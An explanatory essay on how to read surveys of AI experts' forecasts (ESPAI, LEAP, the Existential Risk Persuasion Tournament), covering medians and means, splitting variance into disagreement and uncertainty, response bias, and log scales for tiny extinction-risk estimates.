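# The structure of expert disagreement about AI

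## What surveys of AI experts measure and what a median leaves out

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of the field since at least 2009. They ask when machines will be able to do everything people can do, and how likely the outcome is to be very good or very bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to clarify "what the distribution of opinions actually is" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The public seldom sees that distribution. In January 2024, the headlines about a survey of 2,778 researchers were all variations on one figure, a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That figure was a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, also reported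 that a third to a half of the respondents gave 10 percent or more, depending on the question.

To see how much a median can leave out, take three invented panels of nine people, each estimating the chance of the same event.

| Panel | Answers (percent) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 90 | 10 | about 25 |
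| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 10 | about 28 |

The people in panel A agree to within a few points, and the main remaining question is whether they reached 10 percent separately or copied one another. In panel B the highest answer is 900 times the lowest, so it would be odd to call 10 percent the panel's view. It would be odder still in panel C, where only one of the nine members believes anything close to 10 percent. There it would be useful to learn what the people at 1 percent and the people at 60 percent disagree about.

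The median of panel C is also fragile. If one person at 60 switches to 1, the median drops to 1, and if one person at 1 switches to 60, it jumps to 60. In panel A, no one person's change of mind could move the median. The panels would also differ in their support for a precaution that is justified only if the risk exceeds 30 percent, with no supporters in panel A, three in panel B and four in panel C.

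A quantile is the value below which a given share of the answers falls, and the median is the 50 percent quantile. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25 and 75 percent quantiles, or the width of the middle half of the answers. With nine people, those quantiles are the third and seventh lowest answers, so the interquartile range is 0 points in panel A, 39 in panel B and 59 in panel C. The interquartile range measures spread reasonably well but shape poorly, so a reader couldn't tell from the figures 39 and 59 that panel B's answers are scattered while panel C's are split into two groups.

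Experts' answers can also vary widely in real surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median answer was 25 percent. The bottom quarter of experts answered 10 percent or less and the top quarter answered 50 percent or more, an interquartile range of 40 points.

The median probabilities for a set of outcomes also may not add up to 100 percent. One question in the AI Impacts surveys asks respondents to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the medians for the 2016 survey as 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5, which add up to 80. The total falls short because some people put a great deal of probability on one outcome, and a median doesn't reflect how far above the middle their answers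 are. The means of complete answers would add up to 100.

### Probabilities and dates

A probability forecast attaches a percentage to a stated event, usually with a deadline. A timeline forecast gives either a single date for an event or several dates with a probability for each. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from spring 2026 on when an AI model will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, while the median for the general public was 2037.

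The most cited timeline questions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times. It includes two versions of the question of when machines will surpass people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Respondents put the two milestones more than sixty years apart, although the definitions sound almost identical.

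The headline date for HLMI is the year when the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50 percent, though it is often mistaken for a median answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) bases this average on three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs to estimate that person's probability for every year, then average the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average for 1,714 people reached 50 percent in 2047. If there had been only two respondents, one 90 percent sure of HLMI by 2047 and the other 10 percent sure, the average for 2047 would also have been 50 percent, even though neither of them thought the odds were even.

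In the chart of these curves, a shaded band marks the 95 percent confidence interval, and it is thinner for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that this comes from the larger sample and does not mean that respondents' predictions converged. The interval describes how precisely the survey estimates the average, so with enough respondents it shrinks almost to nothing, however much they disagree.

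Some survey results are meta-predictions, or forecasts of how other people will answer, and these can differ from the forecaster's own probability. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say, when the time came, that the rapid scenario fitted best. After readers objected, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* adopted the question's wording. An expert may be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

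### Who counts as an expert

In an expert survey, the organisers send a questionnaire to a defined population, and each person answers once, without discussion. In a structured elicitation, the organisers choose the participants and take them through set steps, which may include training, written reasons, debate and a chance to revise their answers. A survey reaches more people and gives a better picture of what a profession thinks, while an elicitation gets more thought from each person but uses a small, hand-picked group.

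ESPAI is a survey that uses publication as its test of expertise. The 2022 round went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues for 2023. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2024 round had 1,580, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its results were still unpublished in October 2025. Most questions get fewer answers than these totals because the software assigns them to a random fraction of respondents. Only 774 people answered the 2023 question on full automation of labor.

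Publishing a paper on machine learning shows skill in that field, not necessarily in forecasting. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a structured elicitation that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought in a different sort of participant. Grace and colleagues list 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally. Organisers select superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Nobody has a comparable record on questions about the year 2100.

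The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, describes the project as an attempt to map the full range of views among experts and the public. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP is closer to a survey than to a tournament, though its members also write down their reasons, and they wrote 1.7 million words of them over the first three rounds.

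LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which matters when forecasts change. ESPAI invites a new list of authors each round, so a shift between rounds could come from people changing their minds or from a change in who was surveyed. For 2023, Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with the full sample and found very similar opinions, so a change in who was surveyed is unlikely to explain the earlier dates forecast that year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of 296 researchers, went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, apparently the first time anyone had done this for forecasts of AI progress.

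### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent, compared with 17 percent in 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues that this is ordinary for a list of that size and cites another recent survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4 percent. A low rate biases the results only if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, a problem called participation bias. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary posted on an online forum, objected that researchers who dismiss AI risk may never have opened the survey.

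The low response rate leaves the views of most invited researchers unknown. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more. Only 15 percent of the people invited responded, so the respondents who held this view were about 9 percent of everyone invited. If everyone who didn't respond also held it, the share would be about 94 percent.

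Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Most of these traits were not significantly related to answers about HLMI. Women gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of either group. Researchers in Asia replied somewhat less often, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. A representative sample might therefore have produced a slightly earlier date.

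This check covers careers and demographics, but the reader's objection was about opinions, which other evidence addresses more directly. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few respondents quit when the questions turned to extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. So it is hard to see how enthusiasts already worried about AI could have produced the headline figure.

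That comparison cannot account for people who find the whole subject silly and delete the email. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which such people might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts that there are so many. Suppose there are, that all of them would have answered below 5 percent, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The share of researchers answering 5 percent or above would then fall from 58 to 53 percent, and the median would stay at 5 percent. If people who dismiss the subject made up about one in six non-respondents, the median would drop below 5 percent, so it is less secure than the size of the survey suggests. The spread of answers would hardly change if they made up a tenth, since the share of researchers answering 10 percent or more would fall only from 38 to 35 percent.

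So the disagreement is probably real, but its structure is unclear. How wide is it, and how much of the spread comes from differences between people rather than from each person's own uncertainty? Do the answers thin out evenly from the middle, as in panel B, or cluster in two places, as in panel C? Would the same people give the same answers to a reworded question? Have the people at the edges, whose answers barely affect the median, tended to see something that the middle missed? We also don't know what produces the spread. Profession may explain little of it. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its four kinds of expert on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would give about 20.

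## Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each one

A curve that pools many experts' forecasts can be wide because the experts disagree with each other or because each of them is unsure. If they disagree, it makes sense to ask what divides them. If they share the same doubts, they have little to argue about, and only new evidence about AI is likely to narrow the curve.

A standard formula, the law of total variance, separates the two. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose someone picks an expert at random and then draws a year at random from that expert's own probability distribution. The variance of the resulting year has two parts:

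total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

If Y is the year and I is the expert, then Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I]). The first term is the experts' average individual uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. The formula works for any grouping, so researchers can also use it to split forecasts by scenario.

Here are three more invented panels, each forecasting the year of the same event.

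| Panel | Personal forecasts | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Everyone says 2045, standard deviation 15 years | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| E | Half say 2030, half say 2060, standard deviation 3 years | 9 | 225 | 234 |
| F | Half say 2035, half say 2055, standard deviation 11 years | 121 | 100 | 221 |

In panel E, every member's forecast is 15 years from the overall mean of 2045, so the variance between members is 15 squared, or 225. The members' own uncertainty adds only 9. The total is almost the same as in panel D, where the members agree completely. Someone who saw only the mean and standard deviation of each panel (2045 and about 15 years) couldn't tell the two panels apart.

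A chart of the pooled forecast would reveal the split in panel E, but a chart doesn't always reveal a split. If each member's forecast is a bell curve, panel E's pooled curve has two humps, and the years between them, 2040 to 2050, get less than a 0.1 percent chance. Panel D's pooled curve gives those years 26 percent. Panel F's has a single hump and gives them 24 percent, so it looks much like panel D's, even though panel F's members are split into halves whose forecasts are twenty years apart. The members are each uncertain enough that their forecasts fill the gap between the halves.

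If the event hadn't happened by 2040, half of panel E would be badly wrong, because their expected date would be more than three standard deviations in the past. Everyone in panel D would have given that outcome a 63 percent chance, so they would learn much less from it.

### How the LEAP forecasts divide

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this formula to the forecasts of its expert panel, LEAP. For many quantities, panelists give the values that they think the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three values and average the curves. Across all such questions in the first three rounds, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49 percent of the total variance to uncertainty within experts and 51 percent to disagreement between them. The calculation leaves out questions that panelists answer with a single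 probability, such as whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics.

The raw answers allow a rough check without fitted curves. In the table below, the second column shows the range of the middle half of people's central forecasts. The third shows a typical person's own range, from the median of the 25 percent answers to the median of the 75 percent answers.

| Forecast (percent) | Middle half of central forecasts | Typical personal range | Share of variance from disagreement |
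|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9 to 30 | 9 to 28 | 47 |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 10 to 40 | 8 to 35 | 47 |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 43 | 52 |
| Autonomous vehicle trips, 2030, general public | 5 to 29 | 5 to 20 | 66 |

For experts, the two ranges are nearly the same width on work hours and similar on the other two questions, which fits an even split. These experts hold different views, and each is also uncertain about their own.

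The even split between experts' disagreement and their individual uncertainty also limits how much debate could narrow the pooled forecast. For work hours in 2030, the pooled curve has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the experts talked until their means were identical, but each remained as unsure as before, it would still be about 16 points, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by less than a third.

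The exact shares deserve less trust than the general pattern. The researchers have to assume how each person's probability is spread below the 25 percent answer and above the 75 percent answer, where half of it lies. They say the result depends on this assumption, especially in the tails. The effect can be large because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. For example, if a forecast's quartiles lie 10 points either side of its centre, a bell curve with those quartiles has a variance of about 220, while a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has a variance of about 416. If disagreement between experts contributed another 220, switching from the bell curve to the Laplace distribution would raise the within-person share from 50 to 65 percent. The difference would be smaller for a quantity that cannot go below zero or above 100 percent.

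Members of the public gave narrower personal ranges than experts on autonomous vehicles, although they presumably know less about the subject. Across all questions, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for only 37 percent of the variance in the public's forecasts. A narrow range can reflect knowledge, but it can also come from not having thought of the ways a forecast could fail. People may also give narrow ranges partly out of habit. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) found that some professional forecasters of the euro area economy were persistently more uncertain than others. The individual respondent had a prominent effect on uncertainty, while disagreement depended more on when the survey took place.

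Forecasts of dates also mix disagreement between experts with uncertainty within each one. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. If they do, the median answers were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The typical expert's range between the 25 and 75 percent points is therefore about 26 years wide, not counting the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree this century.

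These three dates describe a typical expert but don't show how far other experts are from it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting both the typical expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. That 55-year interval represents uncertainty. For disagreement, AI Impacts reports the range of experts' probabilities for a single year. A quarter of experts put the chance by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. Those below 1 percent are nearly certain about 2048, which the median expert's wide interval doesn't show. These figures come from curves fitted to the answers, since nobody was asked directly about 2048 or 2103.

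### Whether agreement is a sign of knowledge

Most surveys collect only one number from each person, which doesn't show how uncertain that person is. People sometimes use disagreement between experts as a substitute, assuming that nobody knows the answer if the experts are far apart and that the experts probably do know if they are close together. Economists did this for years with inflation, using the spread of different people's forecasts to measure how uncertain inflation was.

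In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) tested the practice. They pointed out that forecasters can be confident or unsure whether or not they agree with each other. To see which combinations occur, they used a quarterly survey that had asked American business economists since 1968 for both a single forecast and a set of probabilities for the same target. The survey covered the inflation rate and the growth of gross national product (GNP), measured in current dollars. Zarnowitz and Lambros used about 1,700 sets of probabilities for each, from 80 people who had answered regularly.

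They compared the standard deviation of the single forecasts, which measures disagreement, with the average standard deviation of the personal distributions, which measures uncertainty.

| Forecast, 1969–81 | Disagreement (points) | Average personal uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, shortest horizon | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Inflation, longest horizon | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| GNP growth, shortest horizon | 0.39 | 0.81 |
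| GNP growth, longest horizon | 1.14 | 0.98 |

Forecast horizons ranged from about one and a half to about four and a half quarters before the end of the target year. At the shortest horizon, disagreement among forecasters was less than half as large as their own uncertainty, so their agreement did not mean they were confident. For GNP growth, disagreement nearly tripled from the shortest horizon to the longest, while uncertainty rose by only about a fifth.

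Disagreement and uncertainty tended to rise together from year to year, but only weakly. Where the link was statistically significant, an extra point of disagreement usually went with an extra 0.1 to 0.25 points of uncertainty, and at some horizons there was no detectable link. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that one reason is that forecasters have more to fear from an eccentric mistake in uncertain times, so they may pay closer attention to each other and make more similar forecasts. Zarnowitz and Lambros also warn that their samples were small, with 10 to 13 years of data at each horizon.

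The same forecasters show that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. At the longest horizon, their average inflation forecast was too low by an average of 1.2 points over the period, yet their individual forecasts typically differed from each other by only 0.7 points.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain why this can happen. They divide the error in a forecast into a part particular to the forecaster and a part common to everyone, caused by shocks that affect the whole economy. From this they derive that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future common shocks. A shock that pushes all the forecasters' errors in the same direction doesn't add to their disagreement, so disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty only when common shocks are small or predictable. According to Lahiri and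 Sheng, that depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting.

Forecasts about AI do badly on both counts. Many concern events decades away, and a new training method or a chip shortage could throw off everyone's forecasts at once. There is already some evidence of shared error. Experts and superforecasters disagreed in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that both groups significantly underestimated AI progress by 2025.

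A more recent case is a forecast of the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey, the record on the evaluator METR's benchmark was 1.5 hours. Three groups with very different knowledge gave similar forecasts for the record at the end of the year: the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. By early May, before the survey closed, METR had added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the rise the experts and superforecasters expected by December, and slightly more than the public expected.

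The opposite inference, from wide disagreement to high uncertainty, is sounder. An outsider who can't judge which half of panel E is right should be very uncertain about the date. But the panel's members are not uncertain, and an outsider who found good reason to trust one half could be almost as sure as they are. In panel D, choosing one expert to trust would not reduce the outsider's uncertainty.

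### Disagreement at longer horizons

Experts might disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they interpret evidence differently. If they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their views closer. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) found a way to tell these two causes apart for economic forecasts by looking at how disagreement changes with the forecast horizon.

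They used monthly forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, made by an average of 26 private-sector forecasters. Each forecaster predicted the figure for a given calendar year 24 times, from two years before the year ended until its last month. The standard deviation of the growth forecasts was 0.42 points at 24 months, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. For inflation forecasts, it fell similarly, from 0.44 to 0.32 to 0.08.

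The argument depends on growth and inflation tending to return to a long-run average. Suppose two forecasters agree on that average but have different information about the present, and one thinks the economy is growing a point faster than the other. If 95 percent of any departure from the average survives each month, only 29 percent is left after 24 months, and their forecasts for that month should differ by about 0.3 points. At longer horizons, the difference should shrink toward zero. Patton and Timmermann found the reverse, with disagreement greatest at the longest horizons, where current information is least useful. They concluded that the forecasters had different beliefs about the long-run average, or different models of the economy.

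Two further results support the view that forecasters disagree more because of differences in prior beliefs than differences in information. A statistical model that allowed for both fit the data almost as well without the differences in information, but not without the differences in prior beliefs. Forecasters who were more optimistic than others one year also tended to be so the next. At horizons over 12 months, 66 percent of those in the most optimistic third on growth were in that third again the following year, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. However, forecasters disagreed about inflation at short horizons more than the model could explain. *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations* (Ahn and Farmer, 2025), which uses a different survey, similarly attributes long-horizon disagreement about inflation to long-term beliefs, though only in normal times.

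This reasoning needs a long-run average to which things return, and the arrival of a machine that can do every job has none. Without one, differences in information can grow with the horizon instead of fading, so more shared evidence could still reduce the enormous disagreement about AI's distant future. For example, two forecasters might agree that the length of task an AI can handle grows exponentially from one hour. One has seen results that suggest it doubles every six months, and the other has seen results that suggest every eight. They expect 4 hours and 2.8 hours after one year, and 1,024 hours and 181 hours after five. The ratio between their forecasts grows from 1.4 to almost 6, even though they use the same model and differ only in the data they have seen.

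Patton and Timmermann also assume that forecasters know the process that generates growth and inflation, including its numerical parameters, and are unsure only about the current state of the economy. With AI, much of the disagreement is about the process itself. A new result can change both someone's estimate of where AI stands today and their model of how it advances, so information and models are hard to separate.

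Even the basic pattern, disagreement that grows with the horizon, is harder to establish for AI. On LEAP's question about work hours, the pooled standard deviation rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share of the variance due to personal uncertainty falls from 65 to 53 percent. By the variance formula, disagreement grows from about 3.4 points to 15, and personal uncertainty grows somewhat more slowly, from about 4.6 to 16. For drug sales, however, the share due to disagreement falls from 59 percent for 2027 to 52 percent for 2040, and for autonomous vehicles it stays at 47 percent.

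How much the spread of forecasts grows for later years also depends on the scale used to measure it. The middle half of the pooled curve for drug sales runs from 1.1 to 6.8 percent for 2027 and from 8.4 to 53.8 percent for 2040. The 2040 range is eight times as wide in percentage points, but the ratio of top to bottom barely changes, at a little over six in both years. When a share is close to zero today, forecasts for next year have little room to differ in percentage points, whatever the forecasters believe about AI.

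*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* provides more direct evidence that experts interpret the same facts differently. It quotes two experts on the two and a half years since the release of ChatGPT. One thinks that period gives no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. The other calls the progress "qualitatively immense" and thinks highly autonomous systems could follow within five years. Both are interpreting public events, so telling each other about them would not resolve their disagreement. Two quotations can't show how common this is, but they fit a theoretical result that Patton and Timmermann cite, which is that people who are unsure how to interpret a signal may never agree, even after seeing an endless series of identical signals.

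### Whether experts keep their positions

If experts disagree because their outlooks differ deeply, their answers should change little when they are asked again. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from LEAP's first round about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100 percent probability among the levels, and the expected level is the average weighted by those probabilities.

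Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, 74 percent gave a second answer within one level of their first. Another 15 percent moved up by more than one level, and 11 percent moved down by more than one. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Staying within one level is a generous definition of stability. In the first round, the public's mean was 7.18, about 0.7 below the experts', so a panelist could have moved from the experts' mean to the public's and still counted among the 74 percent. The figure also can't show whether the more optimistic panelists stayed more optimistic than the others, because two people at 7.6 and 8.4 could swap places and both would count as stable. Patton and Timmermann, by contrast, tracked each forecaster's rank.

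Among the quarter whose forecasts moved by more than a level, about three lowered theirs for every four who raised them, even though all had lived through the same nine months of AI news. Most of this movement cancels out in the mean, which rose by only a fifth of a level for experts. Some of the movement is probably noise, because people rarely give identical numbers twice. Repeating the question after a few days, with little news in between, would show how much.

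Over nine months, the experts came to agree more on the most likely outcome. The share who gave their highest probability to a technology of the century rose from 38 to 53 percent. The most common choice among superforecasters also changed, from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century. But nine months is a short interval for a question about 2040, and the two rounds of answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* were three years apart.

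## Risk estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

When LEAP asked experts how many American work hours AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of about three. Forecasters can differ by factors of thousands on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates of 0.01 percent and 10 percent are three orders of magnitude apart. When estimates differ this much, a reader's impression depends heavily on the scale of the chart and the choice of average.

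### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject using such numbers in policy but consider the XPT the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind. Its 169 participants, slightly more than half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

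*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons throughout the process.

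The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and the most accurate scored highest. The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

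| Disaster caused by AI | Superforecasters (percent) | AI experts (percent) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73 | 5 | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13 | 12 | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38 | 3 | 8 |

Both groups gave about 0.004 percent for extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid strike, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Karger points out that forecasters can start from a historical rate for natural extinction but have none for AI.

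Four months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when a wrong forecast was unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. The format may also be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained of hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply. Another commenter said that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

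About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common. The experts' median may therefore partly reflect who agreed to spend months on the subject. However, it does not differ greatly from the 5 percent median for extremely bad outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent rather than 3 percent, but that group had only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting each other, and they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together. Neither side has yet proved more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's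 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equal on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Disagreement close to zero

Estimates varied much more within each group than the medians show. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. The top quarter of superforecasters' estimates started at only 1 percent, and their bottom quartile was too close to zero for Narayanan and Kapoor to read off the institute's chart.

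A linear chart hides large differences between small risk estimates because equal distances on it stand for equal numbers of percentage points. On a chart with one millimetre for each percentage point, an estimate of 0.1 percent sits a tenth of a millimetre above the axis, and an estimate of one in a million sits a ten-thousandth of a millimetre above it. Both look like zero, although the first is a thousand times the second. Estimates of 12 and 37 percent are 25 millimetres apart but differ only by a factor of about three.

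Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, compared the individual XPT forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same space. He converted each person's probability of extinction by 2100 into an annual risk. The figures below are for 156 non-zero answers about AI, converted back to the whole period.

| Position among the answers | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
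|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | about 1 in a million |
| Median | 1 percent |
| 95th percentile | 37 percent |
| Highest | 92 percent |

Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the estimates range from one in a million to 37 percent, a factor of nearly 400,000. On a logarithmic chart, where each step is a tenfold increase, this range would cover four steps below 1 percent and about one and a half above it. A linear chart would squeeze those four steps together, so estimates that differ by a factor of up to 10,000 would look nearly the same.

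Differences among tiny probabilities can change which danger people rank higher, even when they expect neither to cause extinction. The XPT's figure for the probability of extinction from natural disasters is 0.004 percent. Going by that figure, someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million considers AI about 40 times less likely than natural disasters to cause it, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent considers AI 25 times more likely to.

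As with LEAP's forecasts of drug sales, the scale also affects whether disagreement seems to grow with the forecast horizon. The difference between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but the ratio of the two medians falls from 200 to 8.

A logarithmic scale has its own weaknesses. It makes 50 and 90 percent look close together, and it can't show zero, which was the answer of seven people, six of them superforecasters. Grilo left the zeros out and assumed these people meant an astronomically small chance. The scale can also make vague answers look like disagreement. Two people who both mean "almost certainly not" might write one in ten thousand and one in ten million, and a chart would put them three orders of magnitude apart. Karger concedes that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts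 of very unlikely events, so differences at the lower end of the range probably mean less than their size on the chart suggests.

### Three averages of the same answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.0001, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 12.2 percent, the median is 1 percent, and the geometric mean of odds, another common way to combine forecasts, is 0.4 percent.

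Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p), so 10 percent is odds of 1/9 and 50 percent is odds of 1. The geometric mean is found by multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability. People use odds because taking the geometric mean of plain probabilities can give contradictory results. If one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 90, that method gives a 30 percent chance that the event happens and a 30 percent chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of the odds, 1/9 and 9, is 1, which is 50 percent either way.

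Changing one answer affects the three averages very differently.

| Average | Original (percent) | Lowest answer cut a thousandfold | Highest answer raised from 50 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the forecasters hold rival theories, one of them is right, and nobody can tell which. If each has a one in five chance of being right, the chance of disaster is the average of their five probabilities. The forecaster at 50 percent accounts for most of that average, and changing the lowest answer from one in a million to one in a billion barely affects it.

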